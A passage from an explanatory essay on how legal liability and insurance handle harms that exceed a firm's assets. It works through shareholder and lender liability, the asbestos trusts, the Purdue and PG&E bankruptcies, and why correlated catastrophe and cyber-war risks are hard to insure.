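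The harder problems are in collecting from shareholders. Alexander (1992), in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens*, pointed out that a state court may have no power over shareholders elsewhere whose only link to the case is their stock. Pursuing thousands of small shareholders could also cost more than it raised. Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, argued that the shares would move to investors whom courts could not reach, such as foreign funds or companies with few assets. Other investors could still profit from the business through contracts tied to the share price. If that were cheap to arrange, the threat of extra liability would hardly affect the share price, and the firm would have little added reason to take care.

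Shareholders might also sell as soon as they heard of trouble. Hansmann and Kraakman would therefore hold liable whoever owned shares when victims sued or when managers first learned that claims were very likely, whichever came first. This stops shareholders from avoiding liability by selling late, but if a disease appears thirty years after exposure, the people held liable may have bought their shares long after the exposure. The price they paid would reflect the risk only if investors had known of it. Until the 1930s, American banking law imposed a milder form of shareholder liability, which capped what each shareholder could owe.

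### Reaching the lenders

Lenders are easier to find than shareholders and usually have more money. They can also refuse a loan or make it conditional on safety measures. In 1990 an American appeals court indicated that a lender with collateral in a contaminated site could be liable under Superfund if it was able to influence how the borrower handled its waste. Burcat, Shorey and colleagues (1991), in *The Law of Environmental Lender Liability*, reported a major impact on the lending industry.

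*How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) showed how such liability can backfire. Suppose the lender in the $60 million loan example must pay the $100 million of harm that the entrepreneur's plant cannot cover. If the lender expects no precaution, it has to charge her $100 million when there is no accident to break even. That is the plant's full value, so she has no reason to take care or to build the plant, although it would be worth building with the precaution. Making the lender liable for half the shortfall is less damaging, but it still leaves her only $12.5 million if there is no accident, compared with $25 million when the lender merely ranks behind victims.

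The result would change if the lender could check that she had taken the precaution. It could then make the precaution a condition of the loan and charge $77.8 million. She would accept because she would still expect to make a profit, and society would get a plant run with proper care. Boyer and Laffont (1997) concluded in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* that when a bank knows less than its borrower about safety or profits, it can be best to make the bank pay for only part of the harm.

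In 1996 Congress reduced lenders' liability by overriding the broad standard of the 1990 decision, which had applied in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, compared plants in those states with plants in the rest of the country. On-site pollution rose by 13.7% relative to other plants, whereas on Pitchford's account cheaper credit should have led to more care. Smokestack emissions, which Superfund did not cover, did not change. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), a later version of the study, finds that investment in reducing pollution fell by 14.7%, with only small effects on production and employment.

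These results suggest that lenders had been influencing their borrowers, at least where they held collateral. The results do not refute Pitchford's model, which concerns lenders that cannot observe care. Because one side of the comparison had only three states, some other regional change could also have contributed, although Bellon found no sign of one in a dozen measures of state economies, taxes and government finances.

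Higher interest rates alone may achieve little. Ongena, Qui and colleagues (2026), in *Priced Only When It Hurts*, found that American banks charged polluters markedly higher interest rates once regulators began testing whether the banks had enough capital to survive a crisis, but the borrowers' emissions did not fall.

Courts can also put pressure on lenders without making them liable, by letting bankruptcy erase fewer clean-up duties. A company that must still clean up its site has less left to repay its lenders. A 2008 ruling against Apex Oil meant that some environmental obligations survived bankruptcy. *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities* found that financially stressed firms with such obligations then faced tighter credit, did more to prevent pollution and reduced their emissions. It reported a 19% reduction among heavy polluters close to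 bankruptcy, but Laura Starks, commenting on the study, questioned whether the ruling could have caused so large a drop. The ruling came during a severe recession and shortly before the Environmental Protection Agency stepped up enforcement, and either could have hit those firms hardest.

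## When claims bankrupt the firm: asbestos, opioids and wildfires

Even a company that never tries to shield its assets can be unable to pay for harm that takes decades to appear. Insurers use the term *long-tail claims* for claims that arrive years or decades after the conduct that caused them. Asbestos, a heat-resistant mineral, is the standard example. Builders, shipyards and factories used it for most of the twentieth century, and their workers breathed in the fibres. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes in the lining of the lungs or abdomen, usually appears between twenty and fifty years after exposure.

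### Why delay makes a firm judgment-proof

A profitable company pays dividends for decades while the disease develops. By the first lawsuit, many shareholders have sold their shares, and the managers who chose the product have retired or died. Future victims cannot stop the company from paying out the money, because courts generally do not let healthy people sue for a disease they may get later. The rules against cheating creditors rarely help them either, because they mostly cover recent payments.

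Suppose the $500 million firm from the earlier examples sells a product that will do $10 billion of harm in thirty years, and its investors expect a return of 8% a year. A dollar invested at 8% grows to about $10 over thirty years, so the harm is equivalent to about $1 billion today. This discounting is not a mistake in itself, because $1 billion set aside now would grow enough to pay every victim.

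But the law does not make the firm set anything aside. If it pays out its profits as it earns them and has $500 million left when the claims arrive in thirty years, the most it can lose is equivalent to about $50 million today. The firm would therefore refuse to spend $60 million on a redesign that prevented all $10 billion of harm. The gap between the harm and the firm's loss is even wider if society uses a lower discount rate than investors do. At 3% a year, the harm is equivalent to about $4.1 billion today.

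### Johns-Manville and the asbestos trusts

Clarence Borel installed asbestos insulation in Texas from 1936 to 1969 and died before his lawsuit came to trial. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against the manufacturers, who had not warned him of the danger. Tens of thousands of workers then sued, many for exposure during the Second World War.

Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected tens of thousands more, at a total cost of at least $2 billion, while its net worth was about $1.1 billion. The filing was a shock because the company was still paying its bills on time, but American law does not require a firm to run out of money before it files. Johns-Manville used Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating while it negotiates a plan to repay its creditors.

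It was hard to decide how to treat people who had inhaled asbestos but were not yet ill. If the court divided the company among those who had already sued, later victims would get nothing, but if the reorganised company stayed liable to later victims, nobody would invest in it and it would be worth less to everyone. The court appointed a lawyer to represent future claimants, and the plan created a trust that took over present and future asbestos claims. The trust received insurance money, bonds, a share of future profits and the right to most of the company's stock. In return, an injunction barred victims from suing the company.

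The trust's planners expected between 83,000 and 100,000 claims over its lifetime. It began paying claims in full in 1988, but within about two years it had received more claims than the planners expected in total. In 1990 it had almost no cash left, and a judge stopped most payments. When regular payments resumed in 1995, the trust paid 10% of the value of each claim. It has since changed that percentage several times, eventually to 5.1%. At that rate, the trust pays $17,850 for a mesothelioma claim it values at $350,000. People who fell ill early and filed quickly received many times what later victims with the same disease received.

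In 1994 Congress wrote a version of the Manville arrangement into the Bankruptcy Code as section 524(g), which applies only to asbestos. A company can pass its asbestos claims to a trust if at least 75% of the claimants who vote agree and the court appoints someone to represent future victims. The trust must be entitled to take a majority of the shares of the company, or of its parent, in specified circumstances. The court must also find that the trust can treat present and future claims in much the same way. The injunction that sends claims to the trust can also protect insurers and parent companies, which gives them a reason to contribute.

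To treat early and late claimants alike, a trust forecasts all its future claims and sets a *payment percentage*, the share of each approved claim it can afford to pay. In a 2010 survey, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that the median trust paid 25% and one paid only 1.1%. The next year the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, counted 60 trusts. They held about $37 billion and had paid $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims.

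Most insulation workers handled the products of many companies, so they can claim from several trusts and also sue companies that are still solvent. A single trust's payment percentage therefore does not measure how much of a victim's whole loss goes unpaid. But as the main producers went bankrupt, lawyers sued companies that had only used asbestos parts or owned buildings that contained asbestos, which moved the cost to businesses with a weaker connection to the harm. By the early 2000s, RAND researchers had counted at least 8,400 defendants. Under the rules then common in many states, a solvent defendant could owe the victim the bankrupt defendants' share as well as its own.

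### Lloyd's and Equitas

Asbestos claims also nearly destroyed Lloyd's of London, the insurance market that covered many American manufacturers and their insurers. Traditional American liability policies covered harm during the policy year, however late the claim arrived. An insurer that had charged a small premium in 1955 could therefore owe money in 1985. Some American courts held that an asbestos disease counted as an injury in every year from first exposure to diagnosis, so one worker's claim could draw on decades of old policies.

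The capital behind Lloyd's came from individuals known as Names, who numbered more than 30,000 at the peak in the late 1980s. Each was liable for losses up to everything they owned. Names invested through syndicates, which re-formed each year. Three years after it began, a syndicate normally closed its books by paying a younger one to take over its remaining liabilities. If the older syndicate had underestimated its asbestos claims, the price was too low, and the newer members bore the difference. Someone who joined in 1985 could have to pay for the illness of a shipyard worker who had inhaled asbestos in 1945.

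Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on its 1988 to 1992 underwriting years. Asbestos, hurricanes, an oil-platform explosion and American pollution claims all contributed. Many Names were ruined. Some sued, alleging that Lloyd's had recruited them while hiding the scale of the asbestos problem, but English courts found no fraud.

In 1996 Lloyd's moved its liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a new reinsurance company, Equitas. Equitas could not sell new policies to cover a shortfall, so if it ran out of money the Names might have faced the claims again. In 2001 it added £1.7 billion to its asbestos reserves. In 2006 Berkshire Hathaway agreed to take on the risk, with up to $7 billion of cover beyond Equitas's reserves. Policyholders got their money, an achievement for a market that had looked close to collapse.

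Lloyd's is a rare test of unlimited liability for investors, which Hansmann and Kraakman proposed for companies. The fortunes of its investors, known as Names, helped pay the claims. But their liability did little to encourage care, because many of those who paid had joined long after insurers wrote the policies and manufacturers exposed the workers.

### Purdue and its owners

Purdue Pharma's owners, members of the Sackler family, saw the lawsuits coming, so delay was only part of the reason liability failed there. The company began selling the opioid painkiller OxyContin in the mid-1990s. About 247,000 Americans died of prescription opioid overdoses between 1999 and 2019, according to the Supreme Court opinion summarised in Law Week Colorado's *Court Opinions*. Other companies also made prescription opioids, so Purdue's share of the deaths is uncertain.

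In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin as less addictive than it was. In an email that May, David Sackler asked how long the family would stay rich: "Until suits get through to the family?" From 1996 to 2007 the Sacklers, who owned Purdue, had withdrawn an average of 9% of its revenue a year, nearly all of it to pay tax on the company's earnings. From 2008 to 2016 they withdrew an average of 53% a year and kept more than half of that after tax. Much of the money went into offshore companies and into trusts that a bankruptcy court could not reach. The Supreme Court put the withdrawals over the decade at about $11 billion, roughly three quarters of Purdue's assets.

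Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court upsets $10-billion opioid settlement because it shields the Sacklers* (2024) reported that claims against the company and its owners totaled more than $40 trillion. That is more than the United States produces in a year. The figure is what claimants asked for, which no court had tested, and is a poor measure of the true harm.

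The first plan would have paid out about $10 billion, including about $6 billion from the Sacklers over time. In return, it would have barred everyone, even people who objected, from suing the Sacklers over opioids. The Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy, and Bloomberg Law reported in *Sacklers to Exit From Complex Purdue Bankruptcy With Billions* that they still controlled $8.7 billion in assets outside the drug industry.

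In June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the plan by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024) sets out the reasoning on both sides. The majority described bankruptcy as a bargain in which a debtor gives up virtually all its assets to escape its remaining debts. The Sacklers wanted to be released from liability without giving up virtually all of theirs. The Bankruptcy Code lets a plan include "any other appropriate provision", but the majority read those words in light of the items listed before them, which all concern the debtor's own claims and debts. It also reasoned that Congress would hardly have needed section 524(g), a special rule to protect third parties in asbestos cases, if courts could already protect third parties in any bankruptcy.

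Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the ruling would hurt victims most. Without a collective settlement, the first people to win in court could take all the available money and leave other victims with nothing. Purdue had also promised to cover its owners' legal costs and liabilities, so lawsuits against them might use up the company's money. Kavanaugh saw no good reason to believe that any victim would recover anything without the release.

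The dissenters' prediction proved wrong. The parties negotiated a second plan under which only creditors who agree give up their claims against the family. The court confirmed it in November 2025 with the support of more than 99% of voting creditors, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* by Davis Polk, Purdue's law firm. The plan took effect on May 1, 2026.

The new plan pays $7.4 billion over fifteen years, and up to $500 million more if the family's foreign drug businesses sell well. Purdue itself paid about $900 million on the first day, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid Settlement* (2026). That leaves about $6.5 billion for the Sacklers to pay, up from their earlier offer of $6 billion. After several years of inflation, the improvement is small at best. But the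 ruling did not deprive victims of the family's contribution, and those who refuse the settlement can still sue.

Purdue's factories and products now belong to a new company, Knoa Pharma, which has no connection with the Sackler family and is not allowed to market opioids. Efforts to collect from the Sacklers, who owned Purdue, continue. In October 2026 a bankruptcy judge refused to stop the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, and the proceeds will help fund the settlement (Colliander 2026, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*).

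Purdue's criminal sentence shows that a larger penalty adds little once a company has nothing left. In April 2026 a federal court fined the company $3.5 billion and ordered it to forfeit another $2 billion. The fine joined the other matters before the bankruptcy court. The Justice Department's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies* explains that the government will credit up to $1.775 billion of the forfeiture for money that goes to state, local and tribal governments through the bankruptcy, so as little as $225 million of the forfeiture may remain to be paid.

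### A solvent company in bankruptcy court

Tens of thousands of people claim that Johnson & Johnson's talc-based baby powder gave them cancer, in some cases because the talc contained asbestos. The company denies that the powder caused cancer or contained asbestos. It tried three times to use bankruptcy to resolve the claims, even though it could easily have afforded the settlements it proposed.

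Texas law allows a company to split in two and choose how to divide its assets and debts between the new companies. In October 2021 Johnson & Johnson used this law to divide its consumer business. One new company kept the products, and the other, LTL Management, took the talc claims and filed for bankruptcy two days later. Lawyers call this manoeuvre the *Texas two-step*. Johnson & Johnson had promised to fund LTL's talc liabilities up to the value of the old consumer business, about $61.5 billion, which distinguishes LTL from the thinly funded subsidiaries that other firms use to keep assets away from victims.

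In January 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed because that promise gave LTL access to so much money that it was not in financial distress. LTL filed again within hours of the formal dismissal, with an offer of $8.9 billion, and lost again for the same reason. A smaller promise might have made the distress requirement easier to meet, but victims could then have attacked the split as an attempt to cheat creditors.

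The third attempt used another new subsidiary, Red River Talc, and a Texas court. Johnson & Johnson announced in September 2024 that the plan offered about $8 billion. The judge rejected it in spring 2025 because of problems with how lawyers had collected their clients' votes and because it released third parties in ways the Purdue decision did not allow. The number of lawsuits rose from about 62,830 at the end of 2024 to about 73,570 by the end of September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *J&J Talc Cancer Suits Rise 17% After Failed Settlement Push* (2025).

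Bankruptcy appeals even to a company that can pay its claims, because bankruptcy can bind people who do not agree, while an ordinary settlement binds only those who sign it. Under section 524(g), a 75% vote is enough to send every talc claim with an asbestos allegation to a trust, including claims from people who are not yet ill.

In July 2026 Johnson & Johnson turned to an ordinary settlement, agreeing with the leading plaintiffs' lawyers on terms under which it would pay $5.5 billion for roughly 76,000 ovarian cancer claims, or about $72,000 each on average before legal fees. The deal requires at least 95% of the remaining claims to be included. The first payment, of no more than $3 billion, is scheduled for 2027 (Johnson & Johnson, 2026). The offer is well below the bankruptcy plan, which Chapman (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement*, puts at $9 billion.

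Doubts about the science explain much of the lower figure. Days before the agreement, the federal judge overseeing about 69,000 of the cases questioned whether plaintiffs could prove that talc had caused any particular woman's cancer. Claims Journal's *Judge Casts Doubt on 69,000 Cases Alleging J&J Talc Caused Cancer* (2026) reports that she gave them until November 19 to explain why she should not dismiss their cases. Juries in state courts have decided both ways, and some have awarded large sums. Talc is therefore weak evidence about firms that cannot pay for the harm they do, because the size of the harm and the company's responsibility for it are still disputed.

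### PG&E and the fires of 2017 and 2018

Wildfires differ from asbestos and opioids because the damage is immediate, and investigators can often trace a fire to one piece of equipment. California also makes it unusually easy to hold an electric utility liable. The state constitution requires payment when a public use damages private property, and courts apply this rule, known as *inverse condemnation*, to investor-owned utilities. A utility is therefore strictly liable for property that its equipment burns. The courts justify this by saying that the utility can spread the cost among its customers.

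Utilities need their regulator's approval to raise prices, though. In 2017 the California Public Utilities Commission refused to let San Diego Gas & Electric charge customers $379 million for fires in 2007, because the company had not managed its equipment prudently. Utilities thus face something close to a negligence rule when they try to pass fire costs on to customers.

In November 2018, a worn hook on a nearly century-old transmission tower broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The tower belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), whose equipment had also started several large fires the year before. PG&E estimated that it might owe more than $30 billion, but its wildfire insurance for the year of the Camp Fire was about $1.4 billion. The company filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

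PG&E settled the fire claims for $25.5 billion. Insurers, which had already paid homeowners and had the right to recover the money from PG&E, got $11 billion in cash, and public agencies got $1 billion. The Fire Victim Trust, for individuals and businesses with uninsured losses, nominally got $13.5 billion, but half of that was in PG&E shares.

The shares had to sell for about $14 each to be worth the promised $6.75 billion. They traded at around $9 when the company left bankruptcy in July 2020, so the trust started more than $2 billion short. Families who had lost their homes now depended on the recovery of the company responsible, and another large fire could have cut their compensation further. The trustee waited for the price to rise, which it did, and had sold all the shares by early 2024. By late that year the trust had paid about 70% of the value of approved claims.

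PG&E's existing shareholders kept some of their investment, although shareholders are supposed to be paid last. The victims had voted to accept the settlement as full payment, so the law treated their claims as satisfied. They had little time to hold out for more. A state law passed in July 2019 let PG&E join a new wildfire fund only if it resolved its bankruptcy by the end of June 2020, and the company needed the fund to attract investors. PG&E's shares, worth about $70 before the 2017 fires, had still lost more than 80% of their value.

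### The wildfire fund and the Eaton fire

The 2019 law created the California Wildfire Fund so that one bad fire season would not bankrupt another utility. Lawmakers planned for $21 billion, half from the shareholders of the three large utilities and half from their customers, through a charge on electricity bills. Each utility covers roughly the first $1 billion of claims in a year, mainly with insurance, and the fund pays the rest. American nuclear coverage is also based on pooling among firms with a similar hazard.

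After the fund pays claims, regulators examine whether the utility acted prudently. The utility owes the fund nothing if it did, but otherwise must repay it, up to a cap equal to 20% of its shareholders' investment in power lines and related equipment. For Southern California Edison, which serves much of the Los Angeles area, the cap was about $4 billion in 2025. The cap does not apply if the utility lacked a valid state safety certificate or consciously disregarded the safety of others.

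If Edison carelessly started a fire that did $20 billion of harm, its shareholders would bear about a fifth of the cost. In the earlier plant example, a firm that stood to lose that share of the harm had accidents five times as often as it should, under both negligence and strict liability. Those numbers do not apply directly to power lines, and the state also inspects utilities and approves their safety plans. But with the cap, preventing fires depends more on those inspections.

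The Eaton fire, which started on January 7, 2025, was the first severe test of the fund. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings in and around Altadena, near Los Angeles. Edison has acknowledged that a disused transmission line may have started it. The fund's administrator warned that the claims could exhaust the fund, which was also supposed to cover every later fire started by any of the three utilities.

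In September 2025 California passed a law, SB 254, that added $18 billion for later fires, again split equally between customers and shareholders. Customers will pay their half through the existing charge, which the law extends from 2036 to 2045. The law also allows Edison to issue bonds, which its customers would repay, to cover Eaton claims that exceed the original fund. It required the administrator to report on alternatives to the fund by April 2026. Edison meanwhile opened its own programme to pay people who agree not to sue. Victims who accept get money sooner, but they settle before a court has decided what caused the fire.

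The fund made large losses payable by spreading them over time and across three companies. It did not add much new capacity to cover losses, because most of its money came from California electricity customers, and one fire was large enough to threaten the entire fund.

### How much victims received

PG&E's victims got about 70% of their approved claims within six years of the Camp Fire, while the Manville trust pays about 5% to people who inhaled asbestos half a century ago. Part of the difference is that PG&E sells a service its customers need and almost none of them can get elsewhere. Investors were willing to finance its settlement because it would clearly keep earning money for decades. Manville had no such captive customers, and it owed money to far more people, most of whom had not yet come forward.

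The Purdue settlement gives most of the money to governments, mainly to treat and prevent addiction. It sets aside $865 million for individual victims, as KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* reports. More than 100,000 people filed individual claims. If 100,000 qualified, they would get an average of $8,650 before fees. Many may not qualify because they cannot find prescriptions from twenty years ago, so delay can leave victims without evidence as well as without the defendant's money.

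Deciding who gets what is also expensive. RAND researchers estimated in 2005 that defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion on asbestos litigation through 2002, and that victims had received 42 cents of each dollar. The rest went to lawyers on both sides and other costs. Trusts were supposed to be cheaper than trials because they pay fixed amounts for each disease, but a cheaper process cannot replace money the company no longer has.

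### Whether the threat of claims made firms more careful

American use of asbestos peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1973, the year of the Borel decision, and had fallen below 50,000 tonnes by 1990. Regulators had begun to limit workers' exposure at about the same time, so lawsuits were not the only cause. They very probably contributed, since few manufacturers would keep using a material that had bankrupted its main producers. But when harm takes decades to appear, liability mostly deters later companies, and the fall came too late for anyone who had worked with asbestos in the previous forty years.

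Purdue is more troubling, because its owners had a clear warning in 2007. According to the Justice Department, the company marketed opioids illegally for another ten years while the owners moved money out. If they kept about 56% of the $10.4 billion they withdrew between 2008 and 2017, they had nearly $6 billion after tax and many years to invest it. They now owe about $6.5 billion, payable over fifteen years. The settlement is closer to recovering those withdrawals than to making the family pay for the harm. Someone in their position could reasonably conclude that moving the money was worthwhile, or at least cost them little.

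PG&E's shareholders suffered a much heavier loss, and the company did change. It shut off power in dangerous winds, and from 2021 it set many of its lines to switch off within a fraction of a second when something touched them. PG&E reported that those lines started about two-thirds fewer fires in 2022 than in an average year from 2018 to 2020. Some of this improvement came at the expense of more frequent power cuts for customers. The company was also under pressure from its regulator and from a federal judge supervising its probation for an earlier gas explosion, so it is unclear how much of the change the bankruptcy caused. In 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over the Camp Fire and was fined about $3.5 million.

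## Why insurers refuse risks that strike everyone at once

PG&E's insurance covered only a small part of what it owed for its fires. Insurers readily offer large amounts of cover only when a risk meets certain conditions. Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982) sets out nine, and O'Reilly's textbook extract, *Characteristics of an Ideally Insurable Risk*, lists six.

Lists of the conditions that make a risk insurable overlap heavily. An insurer wants to sell many similar policies whose losses are independent of each other. It must be able to estimate the probability of a loss and survive the largest possible one. Moral hazard should be limited, and so should *adverse selection*, the tendency of people who know they are at high risk to buy the most cover. The premium must also be low enough for customers to pay.

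Few risks meet every condition. Insurers cover satellite launches, for example, even though launches are few and each loss is large. But a wildfire that can burn thousands of homes in a day falls far short of the conditions, mainly because the losses are correlated.

### What correlation does to a pool

Suppose an insurer sells n policies. The loss on each has variance σ², a measure of how widely it varies around its average. The correlation between any two losses is ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together. The variance of the total is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

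σ²/n + ρσ²(n − 1)/n = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As the insurer sells more policies, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, but ρ does not change. Pooling therefore cannot reduce the variance below ρσ².

The table applies the formula to policies that each have a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss, so the expected loss is always $10,000 per policy. It shows the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the average loss per policy.

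| Number of policies | Independent (ρ = 0) | Slightly correlated (ρ = 0.01) | Always together (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99,500 | $99,500 | $99,500 |
| 100 | $9,950 | $14,000 | $99,500 |
| 10,000 | $995 | $10,000 | $99,500 |
| 1,000,000 | $99 | $9,950 | $99,500 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between losses removes most of the benefit of a large pool, and a correlation that small could easily go unnoticed. It would arise if the losses were otherwise independent but a shared cause, such as a flaw in software that every customer uses, had a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of making them all happen at once.

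Correlation also determines how much capital the insurer needs. Suppose it sells 10,000 of these policies and must be able to pay its claims in all but the worst year in 200, the standard European regulators use. Expected claims are $100 million. If losses are independent, claims exceed about $126 million only once in 200 years, so the insurer needs about $26 million beyond expected claims. If the losses always happen together, there is a 1% chance each year that it will owe $10 billion, so it needs $9.9 billion beyond expected claims.

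The insurer has to pay investors for putting that capital at risk. Suppose they want 8% a year on top of what the capital earns in safe investments. For independent losses, this adds about $2 million to the insurer's costs, and the premium is about $10,200 per policy, ignoring administrative costs. For losses that always happen together, it adds $792 million, and the premium is about $89,200, nearly nine times the expected loss.

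A rule based on the worst year in 200 can miss the rarest disasters. In the example of the shared software flaw, the rule would still require only about $26 million of extra capital, because the flaw strikes once in 10,000 years. If the flaw did strike, the insurer would itself be judgment-proof, with about $126 million to meet $10 billion of claims, or little more than a cent on the dollar.

Customers who know they will all claim together may distrust cheap cover. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) finds that a higher price can attract more of these customers, at least where prices are low. A plausible reason is that an insurer that charges more can pay more of its claims. The paper also finds that the market can settle into a state of failure and stay there.

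### Capital for a loss that rarely comes

The ninefold premium applies to an insurer that covers only one risk, but the insurance market as a whole has far more capital and covers many kinds of risk. In *Should Governments Provide Catastrophe Insurance?*, Jaffee and Russell (2005) describe a once-in-a-century flood that does $50 billion of damage. The expected loss is $500 million a year, and American property insurers then had about $400 billion of capital. Given those figures, it is puzzling that insurers refuse to cover such floods.

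In *Catastrophe Insurance, Capital Markets and Uninsurable Risks* (1997), Jaffee and Russell argued that the main obstacle to insuring catastrophes was timing. Insurers collect premiums steadily but must pay for rare disasters all at once. An insurer that collects $10 million a year against a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion loss would need a century to save the full amount, ignoring interest. There is nearly a 10% chance that the disaster will come in the first ten years, so the insurer needs a large sum from the start.

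American rules and markets discouraged insurers from holding large sums for future disasters. Accounting rules did not let them set up a reserve for a disaster that had not yet happened, so premiums left over in quiet years were taxed as profit. An insurer with a lot of cash also became a takeover target for buyers who wanted to use the cash for other things. After a disaster, investors might hesitate to put in new money because it could go towards old claims.

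This explanation implies that better rules would produce more cover. It fits war less well than it fits American earthquakes and hurricanes, whose losses the industry can afford. Some European countries have let insurers build up tax-favoured reserves for bad years, yet insurers there also exclude war.

### Uncertain odds and the lowest bid

Insurers can estimate the odds of a car crash from millions of past crashes. For a new technology or a very rare event, they may have only a few cases, or none. Economists call a risk *ambiguous* when its probability is uncertain. *Paying the Price* (Kunreuther, 1998) examines how insurers price ambiguous risks that could be catastrophic. Insurers generally charge more than the average of the available estimates.

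Part of this extra charge is a sensible response to correlation. Suppose the 10,000 policies fail independently, but the insurer doesn't know whether the yearly chance of a loss is 0.5% or 1.5%, and thinks the two equally likely. Expected claims are still $100 million, but if the insurer's estimate is too low, it is too low for every policy. To survive all but the worst year in 200, the insurer now needs about $79 million beyond expected claims, three times as much as when it knew the odds. A year or two of claims would show which rate is right for ordinary risks, but for a disaster expected once a century, the uncertainty could last longer than anyone's career at the company.

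Competition makes poor estimates more costly. Suppose five insurers bid for a policy whose true expected cost is $100. Their estimates are right on average, but each is equally likely to fall anywhere between $50 and $150. If every insurer charges its estimate and the customer picks the lowest price, that price will average about $67. This is called the *winner's curse*, because the insurer that wins the business is usually one that underestimated the risk. To break even, all five would have to charge 50% more than their estimates.

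A car insurer that charges too little soon finds out from its claims, but a catastrophe insurer that does the same may appear profitable for decades while taking customers from more careful rivals. The winner's curse, in which the insurer that most underestimates a risk tends to win the business, can therefore make cover too cheap before a disaster and scarce afterwards, once the surviving insurers realize they had underpriced it.

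### When sharing a risk makes it worse

Insurers could in principle handle very large losses by sharing them. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009), in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, show why they may not, even when the market has enough capital for everyone to benefit. Their model assumes that insurers have limited liability and that the risks have *heavy tails*, meaning extreme losses are much more likely than under a bell curve.

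In a simplified example, ten insurers each have $110 million of capital and cover a different town. Each town has an independent 1% chance a year of a $1 billion disaster, so an insurer on its own has a 1% annual chance of ruin. If two insurers share their risks equally, a disaster in either town costs each of them $500 million and ruins both. Sharing therefore doubles each insurer's annual chance of ruin to about 2%.

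Adding more insurers at first raises the chance of ruin. With nine, one disaster costs each insurer $111 million, slightly more than it has, and the chance of ruin is 8.6%. With ten, the cost falls to $100 million each. All ten can survive one disaster, and the chance of two or more in the same year is 0.4%.

So all ten would be safer if they shared their risks, but no small group has a reason to start. Ibragimov and his co-authors call this a *nondiversification trap* and suggest that a central body could help insurers coordinate. The trap occurs only when losses are large relative to each insurer's capital. If each insurer in the example had $600 million, even two of them could reduce their risk by sharing it.

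### War, radiation and disease

Insurers usually exclude a risk they don't want to cover. War exclusions are the oldest important case. Insurers exclude war because it can destroy property across a whole country and governments can start one at any time. Ordinary property policies also exclude nuclear radiation, and nuclear plant operators buy cover for it from specialist pools.

Pandemics caught many insurers by surprise. Many businesses had *business interruption* insurance, which replaces income lost when something stops them from operating. Some insurers thought they had excluded pandemics, but some courts disagreed, as Trout (2025) recounts in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. The British Supreme Court ruled largely for policyholders in January 2021, while most American courts sided with insurers, often because the virus had not physically damaged the property. In 2020 the London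 market drafted clauses that exclude communicable disease from property policies.

Life insurers came through the same pandemic fairly well. Trout's explanation is that they had modelled epidemics and held capital for them. Their experience shows that insurers can cover a correlated risk when they have good data and the likely losses are small relative to their capital. Covid-19 was a fairly mild test, though, because it mostly killed older people, who tend to have less life insurance.

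### State-backed cyberattacks

In 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread through companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed Russia, which denied it. The drugmaker Merck claimed $1.4 billion under a property policy that excluded "hostile or warlike action". New Jersey courts held that the exclusion did not apply to the attack, and the insurers later settled.

In August 2022, Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks from specialised cyber policies, beginning in March 2023. It warned that losses could "greatly exceed what the insurance market is able to absorb" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2022). A later bulletin, *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), gives a reason for singling out states. A criminal gang wants a ransom, but a government may want to stop another country from functioning, so its attack may be designed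 to cause many losses at once.

The rules leave insurers some choice. The strictest clauses exclude every state-backed attack. Others exclude attacks that form part of a war, as well as attacks outside war that significantly impair a state's ability to function or defend itself. Some of these clauses still cover losses outside the impaired country. If a foreign government shut down one country's payment system, for example, a company could claim for its affected computers elsewhere but not for those in that country. Since January 2025, Lloyd's insurers have had to use a clear and separate grant of cover to insure against cyberattacks in a conventional war.

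This wording is more precise than the clause in Merck's policy, but it is largely untested. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), asks whether an impairment would still count if the state recovered quickly. Establishing who launched an attack may also take a long time, while the victim needs money at once. Lloyd's wanted clauses to specify how the insurer and policyholder would settle who was responsible. *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), a list from the LMA, the association of Lloyd's insurers, includes many clauses that don't specify this, and requires insurers using those clauses to explain to Lloyd's how they will settle it.

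Outside Lloyd's, many insurers still use wording close to a war clause from before the Second World War. But Rosanes (2026), in *Cyber-war exclusions spread through homeowners endorsements*, reports that exclusions written for cyberattacks are appearing in the personal cyber cover that American insurers add to home policies, even as some of these policies offer up to $2 million.

### Uninsurable, or too expensive?

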